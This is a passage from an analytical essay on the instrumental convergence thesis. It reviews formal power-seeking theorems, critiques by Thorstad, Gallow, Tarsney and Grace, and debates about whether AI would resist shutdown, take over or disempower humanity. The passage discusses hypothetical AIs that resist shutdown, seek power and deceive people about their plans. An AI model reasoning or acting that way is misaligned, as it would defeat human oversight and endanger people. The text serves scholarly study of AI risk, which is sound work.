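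Part of the dispute over probabilities may also be about timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 22 people estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20 per cent and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. But according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within the next thousand years. They could accept much of the argument and still think it has little bearing on what to do now.

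A fourth possibility is that people think other risks are enough to worry about. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*) asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most, and 3,718 answered. About 11 per cent named malicious use, 10 per cent other misuse and 9 per cent misinformation. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and 4 per cent named alignment and control. The other 97 per cent may still take existential risk seriously, since someone can fear extinction but worry more about a harm that seems more likely or more immediate. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the five scenarios that caused the most concern ranged from false information to the spread of dangerous weapons. None requires an AI with goals of its own, yet the median respondent put a 5 per cent chance on extinction or something equally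 bad.

Finally, some people may object only to the way others illustrate the danger. One of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents wrote of being worried about how people use much less intelligent systems, not about a rogue AI like HAL 9000 or Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films. One of Field's respondents complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" in the assigned passage. Marcus's phrase "science fiction fantasies" is another example, although he also had arguments against the paperclip machine. This reason has the weakest evidence, because nobody has counted these scattered remarks. The people who made them might also reject the argument if it were presented without killer robots.

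Many researchers may have no settled reason for leaving the thesis out. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a forum post, suggests that most people in machine learning assume things go well by default, rather than confidently believing that AI will, and see no need to change anything until there is overwhelming evidence of danger. If so, it is a mistake to ask why they rejected the thesis, because they never weighed it.

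### Is leaving it out a fault?

The standard argument for AI risk fails if any of its necessary premises fails, so critics can reject it without discussing all of them. Someone with good grounds for thinking that nobody will build very capable AI with goals doesn't need to consider what such an AI would find useful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces disagreement about losing control of AI to what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. The convergence thesis bears mainly on how they will behave, so a critic who disputes the forecasts about ability can legitimately disagree without addressing it.

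But this works only if the critic is very confident. If a critic puts the chance that people will build such systems at 1 per cent, the risk from this argument is at most 1 per cent, whatever the truth about convergence. If the critic puts it at 30 per cent, the total risk depends heavily on the later premises. It is 15 per cent if there is a 50 per cent chance that such systems would seek power and disempower humanity, and 0.6 per cent if that chance is 2 per cent. A critic who is only fairly sure that AI won't have goals still needs a view on what would happen if it did.

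Critics are more clearly at fault for leaving the thesis out when they use an argument it was meant to answer. LeCun and Zador, for example, argued from evolution in their article without replying to Omohundro. Anyone who says that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI also needs to address the thesis.

The same test applies to people who are worried about AI. Those who warn of misuse don't need the thesis of convergent goals, and including it would only give opponents something else to dispute. But anyone who says that an AI with a harmless task would try to take over the world has to explain why.

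## Theorems and formal models of power-seeking

Turner complained that nobody in the 2019 debate had said which situations and objectives they meant. Anyone who wants to prove the convergence thesis has to specify both, define power, and find a way to compare how many goals make power useful with how many do not.

The comparison is the hardest part. Shutdown is the best outcome for infinitely many possible goals and the worst for infinitely many others, so we can't compare them by counting. We need a probability distribution over goals, or something that serves the same purpose. We can use a distribution that expresses our ignorance to say what to expect from an agent we know nothing about. To predict what real AI systems will do, we would need the distribution of goals that training actually produces, which nobody has.

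Even a perfect proof that most goals make power useful would establish only the weak thesis, not the strong one.

### Regions and resources

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made one of the earliest attempts at a formal model of power-seeking in 2015. Thorstad (2024) describes their model in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent decides what to do in each region and how to divide its resources among them, and spending resources in a region may yield new ones. The agent scores each region separately, adds up the scores over all regions and steps, and follows the strategy with the highest total.

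The theorems are about what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a way of acting in a region that always returns the resources the agent put in and sometimes returns more. They proved three results:

- If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there.
- If the extra resources would raise its score elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region, in this way or a better one.
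- If the agent does care about the region, but by no more than an amount c, every optimal strategy still takes resources from it whenever they would raise the score elsewhere by more than c.

Suppose people live in one region, and the most the agent could lose by ruining it is 20 points. If the region's resources are worth 30 points when used elsewhere, the agent will take them. If they are worth 10, the theorem doesn't determine what it will do. Yudkowsky's argument at the roundtable depended on the same comparison.

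Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 1, 0 or spoiled. Spoiling a 1 releases a unit of energy, which can turn a 0 into a 1. The agent gives each region a weight and tries to maximize the weighted number of 1s. If the human region has a weight of 0.3 and another region has a weight of 1, the agent gains 0.7 each time it spoils a 1 in the human region to make a 1 in the other. If the human region has a weight of 2, the agent moves energy into it instead. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think people would do badly even then, because the agent would fill the human region with 1s, and people want something more complicated than that.

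Thorstad replies that the theorems don't support this last claim. He also finds the results for indifferent agents unsurprising, and compares them to his own indifference to coffee beans, which he grinds every morning. The model has no distribution over goals, so it can't be used to estimate how likely an AI is to care so little about people. An AI's designers set the weights, and Thorstad sees no reason why they would give a low weight to the region where they live. They could also cap how much the AI can gain from any region, or make it avoid acts that people would probably judge catastrophic.

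These are good objections to using the theorems as evidence that AI will be dangerous. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a fair point that anyone who thinks an indifferent AI would ignore us has to explain why taking our resources would not be worth the effort.

### Power as average attainable value

Turner wanted a result that didn't depend on how much an agent cares about people. His theorems first appeared in December 2019, three months after the debate, and he revised them for a conference in 2021. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, as Russell did for his coffee robot. It holds the environment fixed and examines what happens as the rewards change.

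For a reward function R, which gives each state a reward, let V(R, s) be the most reward an agent can expect to collect if it starts in state s and acts perfectly. The power of a state is, roughly, the average of this over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(R, s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent values a reward one step from now compared with the same reward immediately. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1, where the agent values distant rewards as much as immediate ones.

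Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can settle in either of two states, it will pick the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4. Money increases power in this sense because it gives a person more options, and prison reduces it.

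### Three outcomes against one

In a simple model, an AI can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and later choose one of three others. If the values of all four outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so continuing to run is the better choice in three cases out of four.

Turner and colleagues obtained this kind of result without assuming any particular distribution. A goal that strongly favours shutdown might give it a value of 10 and give the other three outcomes values of 3, 2 and 1. These four values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In six of them the 10 stays with shutdown, and in the other 18 it goes to an outcome that the AI can reach only by running. The count is the same for any four different numbers.

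They call the set of all these rearrangements an orbit. They say an action is optimal for "most" reward functions when, within every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative.

The proof for larger environments works by swapping rewards. Suppose the futures that follow action A include a copy of the futures that follow action B. Swapping the rewards of the copy and the original turns every goal that favours B into one that favours A. No two goals turn into the same one, so the goals that favour B can't be in the majority.

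These models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, and it is easy to find a copy of such a state among a running agent's possible futures. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who meets a ghost ends on one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is best under most assignments of rewards to the game's states, although very few of those assignments resemble the real scoring system.

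The general theorem guarantees only a tie or better, which is weaker than the three out of four cases in the example. Turner and colleagues also show that the definition of power does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. They describe a small environment in which one move gives more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals, because the move that opens more options is a less direct route for most goals.

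The theorem about shutdown also assumes an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so temporary losses of reward don't affect its choices. If the AI had to fight its operators to keep running, and received very low reward throughout, that would not affect its choice as long as the fight eventually ended.

Costs that do count can change the result a great deal. Let the four values be random numbers between 0 and 1, and let *k* be the cost of resisting shutdown. The share of goals for which resistance is best is then

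3/4 − *k* + *k*⁴/4

If the penalty for resistance is 0.25, this comes to about 50 per cent, and if it is 0.5, about 27 per cent. So even if having more options would help with most goals, only a minority of goals may justify accepting a large penalty to have them.

### What training does to the count

Training can also change the result. Suppose that with probability *t* it succeeds in giving the AI a goal for which accepting shutdown is best, and that otherwise the AI's goal is random, as before. The chance that the AI does better by keeping running is now

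3/4 × (1 − *t*)

If *t* is one third, this is one half, and the bias against shutdown is gone. If *t* is 0.9, this falls to 7.5 per cent. The theorem is still true, because most rearrangements of the AI's goal would still favour running, but training does not produce all the rearrangements equally often.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

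Training could also push the other way. A developer who rewards an AI for finishing long projects is rewarding outcomes the AI can reach only while running. If there is a 0.9 probability that training makes one of those outcomes the most valued, and the goal is otherwise random, staying on is best 97.5 per cent of the time. So the figure for a real system could be much higher or much lower than three quarters, and we can't tell which from the theorem.

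### From optimal policies to trained networks

The theorems describe agents that act optimally in small worlds they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues caution that real tasks are seldom like this and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They write that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

One of their appendices explains why it matters whether an AI acts perfectly. You could buy a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery, because you don't know which ticket will win. An AI can't benefit from options it doesn't know how to reach, so a state with fewer options may give it more power in practice if it knows how to use them all. This need for knowledge resembles Carlsmith's condition that an AI must recognise seizing power as an option.

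Researchers have since tried to extend the theorems to more realistic agents. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli covered a wider class of decision-makers, which need not be optimal. They suggested, in what they called "speculation", that advanced systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, would seek power for most settings of the reward function. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) assumed that a trained agent has learned some goal compatible with its training, and reasoned about the set of all such goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which reviews this literature, points out that their approach replaces the assumption of optimality with another idealisation, and emphasises that the results describe tendencies across possible goals, which need not hold for any particular agent.

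Turner himself later gave a reason to doubt that results about optimal policies apply to trained networks. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a network trained with rewards need not end up seeking reward. If he is right, we can't predict what a network will do by working out which behaviour would earn the most reward.

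### Thorstad's challenges

Most of Thorstad's objections would apply even if trained networks were perfect optimisers. He argues that the theorems do not establish the conclusion that the case for AI risk needs. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and they say they don't yet understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. In their sense of power, an AI that wants to save the whales gains power whenever it becomes better able to save them. If we measure power by an agent's own goal, even an agent that most wants to be shut down could seek power by shutting itself down.

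In his 2024 and 2026 papers, Thorstad makes another objection with an example called Dreamland. He replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do outside, and Turner's theorem then implies that most goals favour going in.

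In the example of three outcomes against one, suppose that accepting shutdown instead lets the AI choose among ten dreams. If all 13 outcomes have independent random values, the chance that staying outside Dreamland is best is only three in 13, or 23 per cent. Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem can either accept this result, in which case developers can solve the problem by telling AIs about Dreamland, or reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dreams are much the same. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but it depends on how agents value outcomes and not just on how many outcomes there are.

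One can reasonably defend the count by also assuming that the agent has goals about the outside world. Such an agent would hardly care which dream it had, but would care a lot about the different things it could do if it kept running, so Dreamland is effectively one outcome for it. The assumption is plausible, since many of the goals that developers want AI systems to pursue are of this type. But the theorem was supposed to work without an assumption about what the agent's goals are like.

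Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a real agent by rearranging its goals. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, far more rearrangements would make him a criminal, but he would be no more likely to commit a crime. He thinks an AI with a reasonable capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training would be in a similar position, so it would not be a lucky accident if it preferred being shut down to disempowering humanity.

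Thorstad believes that *t* in the earlier calculation is high for an intelligent agent. The theorems are no evidence against this, because they don't model learning. But his example doesn't show that he is right either. He had human parents and genes, and we don't yet know how reliably training gives an AI values it will still act on when it has a real opportunity to gain power.

### Gallow's random desires

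Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, much of what Thorstad disputes. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we should treat her desires as a random sample from all possible desires. He then asks whether that would make catastrophe the default outcome, as Bostrom suggested.

Gallow represents Sia's desires by giving a number to each way the world could turn out. He assumes that the expected value is the same for every world, and that a value is as likely to be a given amount above it as the same amount below. He also assumes the values are independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes any other.

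In a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, whatever the acts are, so Sia is as likely to turn down an offer of resources as to accept it. If there are three or more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. This result also requires the random values to follow a bell curve. A gamble between two worlds has a value somewhere between theirs, so it is less likely than a certain outcome to be either the best or the worst option. Gallow doubts that this bias favours power, because an AI that improves its own mind may not know what it will choose afterwards, which leaves more to chance.

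He finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of choices. The first is towards acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait and see the next one tomorrow. If there are ten prizes and her desires are random, today's prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will usually wait. The second is towards keeping her present desires, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. If she keeps them, she can later choose the better of two outcomes by her present standards, but if someone changes them, she may choose the worse one. In a simple case where all the values are independent, she prefers to keep her desires two times out of three.

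These results resemble Turner's, but Gallow warns that a bias towards having more choices is not the same as a bias towards survival. He describes a game in which Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because so many possible plans begin with a round of roulette, a Sia who commits to a plan at the start is likely to play, even though it might kill her. Gallow also thinks a world without people might offer an AI fewer choices, since other agents constantly force us to make decisions.

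He adds that a bias towards an act doesn't make the act likely. People who have to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but are unlikely to choose either. He concludes that the three biases may give us some reason to worry but don't make catastrophe the default.

A reader who commented on Gallow's draft objected that none of his examples let Sia do anything like improving her technology. The reader thought we should ask whether the best plan usually begins with such an improvement, rather than whether one particular plan beats another. Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes work against each other in that case. More plans begin by gaining power, but those plans also tend to be less predictable, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

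The answer depends heavily on his assumption of independence. Suppose an agent has ten days to adjust a dial that starts at 0. Each day it can move the dial by 0.01 in either direction or leave it alone. Or it can spend the first day building a tool that moves the dial by 0.1 a day for the other nine days.

Suppose the agent wants the dial as close as possible to a random target between −1 and 1. Building the tool is better for about 85 per cent of targets. Now suppose, as Gallow does, that each position has an independent random value. The agent can finish in 21 positions without the tool and 19 with it, and three of these are the same, so there are 37 positions altogether. The agent can reach the best position only with the tool in 16 of the 37 cases and only without it in 18, so building the tool no longer has an advantage.

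Under Gallow's assumption, two nearly identical worlds differ in value as much as any other two. Few goals that anyone would train an AI to pursue are like this. An agent that wants the dial at 0.8 would normally prefer 0.7 to 0.1, and an agent that wants paperclips would normally prefer a million to a thousand. His model therefore probably understates how useful resources and technology are for ordinary goals, although it is a fair test of the claim that power would be useful even for completely random goals.

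### Tarsney's framework

Tarsney doesn't assume independence. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes, and it always maximises expected utility. Its goals are random but meet three conditions: swapping the values of any outcomes never changes a goal's probability, every range of possible values has some chance of occurring, and the agent is not indifferent between all the outcomes.

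He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. Suppose an agent with random goals can choose between two situations, and the first offers every option the second does, plus some others. The agent is more likely to choose the first, but not certain to, because it may have no use for the extra options. If the first situation lets the agent do better whatever its goals are, the agent will choose it with probability 1 and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

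This covers several of the goals on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. With some idealisation, an agent that survives could do nothing and get the same result as if it had died, so survival does not reduce its options. It can also ignore free information. Money and computing power help with almost everything, though Tarsney admits that this requires more idealisation.

Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make the thesis true but uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary, but thinks they still matter because they show that agents may make sacrifices or take risks for power. The more serious limitation is that most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so neither of the resulting situations includes all the possibilities of the other.

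Tarsney can compare some of these situations by relabelling the outcomes, as Turner does. But he proves that no complete ranking of situations by power correctly predicts, for every pair, which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. His proof uses an example, shown here with ten outcomes. The agent can either rule out one outcome and get one of the other nine at random, or choose one outcome and raise its probability to 3 in 12, leaving each of the others at 1 in 12. The table gives the expected value of each option for two kinds of agent.

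| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the only good outcome. Without knowing which kind is more common, we can't say which option a random agent will probably choose. So Tarsney finds some truth in the convergence thesis but doubts it predicts much when we know very little about an agent's goals.

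Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome, so no other situation can be better for it, whatever its goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so most agents that maximise expected utility would want it unless they already expected to do very well without it or getting it required very large sacrifices. This supports Carlsmith's view that a very weak form of convergence is enough if an AI is far ahead of everyone else. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing AIs and people, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope to control everything.

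Tarsney leaves open how often one agent's gain in power is another's loss. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having taken it from the others. When agents want different things and refuse to give way, power must be at least partly competitive, but Tarsney doesn't work out when an agent would want to disempower everyone else.

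He also doesn't argue that real AI systems will have goals that resemble random ones. Training might reliably produce systems that dislike seeking power, or whose values are close enough to ours that their power would do no harm. He most wants to know how likely an AI is to seek power when it will probably fail and the consequences of failure are severe. To calculate that, someone would first have to justify a particular distribution of goals.

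## How strong a thesis the argument needs

A theorem about which goals make power useful cannot show how far an AI would go to get it. Thorstad's 2026 paper is about this gap. He argues that the case for AI risk needs the strong thesis, but its supporters have mostly defended a weaker one.

He begins by pointing out that convergence supports two premises of Carlsmith's argument. It is the main reason to expect misaligned systems to seek power. It is also a reason to expect alignment to be difficult, because if power helps with almost every goal, developers will struggle to find a useful goal it doesn't help with. A flaw in the idea of convergence would therefore weaken both premises.

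The argument needs a claim that Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is close to the strong thesis. The claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue things such as power so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because we expect to fail, but also because most of us find the prospect unappealing.

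Still, the argument may not need a claim about "a wide range" of agents. Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways. Very few people have tried to conquer a continent, but those few have started terrible wars. Suppose developers train 100 AI systems independently, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being one that would try to disempower humanity. The chance that at least one would try is

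1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

Real systems are not independent, because developers use similar methods, and a single power-seeking system would have to contend with the other 99. But if one system could succeed, a claim about a small minority would be enough, so Thorstad asks for slightly more than the argument requires. His main point still holds, because even that minority would have to seek power to a catastrophic degree, and the fact that power is useful does not show that any AI will do so.

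### The argument from misalignment

Thorstad thinks one of the most common informal arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit has two premises: that people will soon deploy many misaligned AI agents, and that misaligned agents would probably pursue some things far enough to disempower humanity. He objects that "misaligned" has to mean something much worse in the second premise than in the first. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it.

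He describes two faults that would be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives far too little weight to human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", the AI values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. Suppose an AI counts disempowering humanity as a loss of a million points and each paperclip as a gain of one. It will accept the loss for a million and one extra paperclips. Raising the penalty to a billion only raises the number of paperclips needed. But if paperclips could never add up to more than 1,000 points, the original penalty would be more than enough to deter it. So whether an AI's goal has a limit can matter more than how heavily the AI penalizes harm.

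Supporters of the argument have real examples of training that went wrong. In one, designers rewarded a program for having few dry tomato plants in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, designers who wanted a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick, and it stood the brick on end and let it fall. A third program, which had learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, cut down whole forests elsewhere. Stuart Russell has imagined the same kind of mistake on a larger scale, in which an AI that has to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials.

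Thorstad accepts that faults like these will occur and that some will escape notice. But he points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the misalignment a catastrophe would need. Language models already understand a great deal about morality, so their users don't have to reduce a goal to a crude formula. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it answered that it would not, because the goal was to save lives and not "create unnecessary harm".

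This is evidence against the idea that a capable AI would follow instructions so literally that it killed people. But the tomato and Lego programs went wrong because of the rewards used to train them, whereas Thorstad changed only the instruction he gave to an already trained model. A model can interpret instructions sensibly and still have learned something undesirable from badly chosen rewards. For instance, if the people who rate its answers prefer ones that merely look correct, it may learn to produce those.

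The model's answer also shows only what it says it would do. Thorstad himself observes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity "would hardly serve its goals by telling us of its plans". Both a trustworthy AI and a sufficiently clever deceptive one would refuse to infect everyone, so we cannot tell from the refusal which we have. GPT-4o was probably not hiding anything, but the argument is about AIs that could. We would learn more by giving a model the means and a reason to do something harmful, then watching what it did.

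Thorstad also expects that as developers train AI systems in more varied situations, the systems will pursue the wrong goal less often in new ones. That is plausible for most situations, but no developer can train an AI on a real chance to take over the world. If an AI got such a chance, its behavior would depend on what it had learned from much less tempting opportunities.

Other philosophers still use the convergence argument. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on AI risk, list it as one of three challenges to alignment, along with the likelihood that AIs will form goals that conflict with ours and the uninspiring record of alignment techniques. Goldstein also co-wrote one of the papers Thorstad cites on the moral understanding of language models. So one can be impressed by that understanding and still think that convergence makes alignment harder.

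In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) concedes that people making general arguments for AI risk rarely examine what else an AI wants, and he calls his own 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of this. He names Thorstad and Gallow among those who had already made similar criticisms.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

Thorstad does not address whether AIs will maximise anything at all. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who also led the large surveys of AI researchers, counts this question among the gaps in the argument. She distinguishes ordinary goal-directed behaviour from utility maximisation, which means always doing whatever scores best by one fixed standard.

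A maximiser has a reason to control anything that affects its score. If one agent wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, red cubes could satisfy both, but the agents may still fight over the energy needed to make them. Grace argues that we can't assume every system that tends to bring about some result has such a reason for control. No physical machine can work out the best action in every situation, so all real agents fall short of maximising, some much further than others. Her scale runs from an ordinary thermostat to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

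She thinks buyers may prefer something in between. A robot that followed a huge number of "if this happens, do that" rules could reliably tidy a house without ever looking for a new way to do it. If strong maximisers cause disasters when their goals are slightly wrong, weaker ones should cause smaller problems that customers notice and dislike. Employers, too, often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who promote the company's success in unexpected ways.

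Some researchers reply that an inconsistent agent would have a reason to make itself more consistent. Grace doubts that this would always work. An agent might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, so it decides to value them equally. It now prefers bananas to pears, pears to apples, and apples to bananas, so its preferences are still circular.

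Some of the futures Grace sketched in 2022 now look less likely, including one in which people mostly wanted systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. Companies have since built agents that work on long tasks, and these agents need to be fairly consistent. An agent with a 0.9 probability of getting each step right will complete a 20-step task correctly only 12 per cent of the time, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. An agent that can do so throughout a long software project has part of what it would need to carry out a plan of its own.

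But Grace's distinction still matters, because an agent may get around every obstacle within a job and never look for opportunities outside it. She says it is an empirical question how goal-directed an AI has to be to cause a disaster, and how quickly training or commercial pressure will produce such an AI. She concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

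### Trade and the law

Grace also illustrates the difference between the weak thesis and the strong one with her own wish for some good romance. Taking over the universe would help with that if it required no resources or effort, but it would require so much of both that she never considers it. Defenders of the argument reply that a superintelligence would need far less.

In a July 2024 comment on Carlsmith's essay on the EA Forum, Matthew Barnett argued that even an easy conquest might not be worthwhile for an AI. An AI with a strange goal could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and spend the money on a gigantic number of paperclips. War destroys resources, and an AI that started one would face resistance from people and from other AIs whose plans it threatened. If it lost, they might shut it down. Barnett expected any future war for control of the world to be between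 mixed coalitions of people and AIs. He added that almost no one else on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him.

Whether this works depends on how much the AI could get peacefully. Let *s* be the share of the world's resources it could earn by lawful means, *d* the share that a war would destroy, and *p* its chance of winning. If it would be left with nothing after a defeat and values each unit of resources equally, it does better to fight when

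*p* × (1 − *d*) > *s*

Suppose a war would destroy 30 per cent of the world's resources. An AI that could earn half of all resources peacefully should fight only if its chance of winning is above 71 per cent. If it could earn only 1 per cent, it should fight if that chance is above about 1.4 per cent. A paperclip maximiser is therefore a poor example for Barnett, because it compares the huge number of paperclips it could buy with the even larger number it could make if it owned everything.

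The objection is stronger for an AI that gains less from each further unit of resources. If the value it places on resources grows only with their square root, the AI that could earn 1 per cent needs about a 12 per cent chance of winning before it should fight. If it is content with 1 per cent, it has no reason to fight. Most people's wants are limited in roughly this way, and no individual could conquer everyone else, so peace among people is weak evidence of how an AI with unlimited wants and much greater power would behave.

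Another reader replied that Barnett was simply denying a premise of the standard argument, that takeover would be easy. Barnett answered that something can be easy and still not worth doing. Compromise may also become more attractive as conquest gets easier, so an AI might calculate that conquest would leave it one paperclip worse off than compromise would. This is possible, but the formula shows that it depends heavily on *s*. If the AI is nearly certain to win and a war would destroy almost nothing, it will prefer peace only if lawful trade would give it nearly everything, or if it wants much less than everything.

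The same reader pointed out that people could lose control without a war. AIs might spread an ideology so persuasive that people willingly starved to feed a growing robot economy, or they might bribe politicians to legalise factories whose waste heat boiled the oceans. Barnett thought the second case would be violent and unlawful, and the reader answered that the AIs could lobby legally instead. Barnett had already conceded that his argument did not cover a peaceful takeover in which people gradually handed over control. So trade and law give many AIs a reason not to attack, but do not guarantee people will keep their power.

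Grace compares AIs with corporations, which also pursue goals that differ from ours, do things no individual could do, and seek power. Corporations cause real problems, but people mostly keep them under control. One can answer that corporations consist of people, or that they are not smart or coherent enough to take over. She replies that the argument for AI risk then has to include these differences, because without them it would also imply that corporations will destroy us.

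### More than one goal

Barnett was willing to imagine an AI with a single odd goal, but Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), denies that such an AI could be very intelligent. He argues that evolution gave animals many partly conflicting values that respond to different circumstances. For example, a hungry person eats freely, while a less hungry one remembers wanting to lose weight. Heylighen thinks having many values makes us adaptable, because each keeps the others from going to extremes. He says that language models have absorbed a similar mixture from human writing, and that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, however good it was at chemistry.

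Heylighen objects to convergence on the grounds that nobody could calculate which steps would best serve a single goal in the real world. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, an AI would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds, software bugs and every living person. It would also have to work out how its solutions interacted, since replacing wood with metal to avoid termites would mean more rust. Philosophers and AI researchers call the difficulty of deciding what is relevant the frame problem. He argues that our many values solve it by directing our attention, and that an AI that ignored all values but one would be overwhelmed.

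The calculation is impossible, but an AI doesn't need to complete it. No computer can examine every possible game of chess, yet chess programs beat the best human players by searching the more promising moves. Similarly, an AI could gain a dangerous amount of power without removing every obstacle. It could start with the few that mattered most, as companies and armies do. If language models have learned from people what is relevant, they can apply this to harmful plans as well as useful ones.

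The point about many values is more persuasive. Carlsmith's essay gives a good example, in which you want to spend the next week with your family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let you check the paperclip again and again, but you would have to leave home for a month of hacking and construction. You would stay at home, even if you had no moral objection to conquest. Carlsmith adds that an AI might be powerful enough to take over without giving up its other goal, so that goal would not hold it back.

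Power is still useful to an AI with several goals, since money, for example, helps with most of them. Having several goals does make an AI less likely to sacrifice everything else for power, provided that doing so would harm at least one of those goals. But an AI that wanted paperclips, staples and drawing pins would have no more reason to spare us than one that wanted only paperclips.

### The argument without convergence

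Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, leave the convergence thesis out of the premises altogether. They reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

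Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. An AI that escaped our control would need general intelligence like ours, but much greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI with a general's kind of intelligence could also ask whether its final goal was worth pursuing, and could change it.

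They do discuss convergence when they ask whether instrumental intelligence would be enough for the first premise. They imagine a hugely improved Go program, AlphaGo+++, that thinks "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and plans to rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They argue that the program would have to consider things outside the game to think this way, and ask why it could not then also see that some things matter more than winning at Go.

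Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, responds to this argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepts that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, but argues that it would need some standard by which to judge them. If a paperclip maximiser asks whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, its standard is still the number of paperclips. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal.

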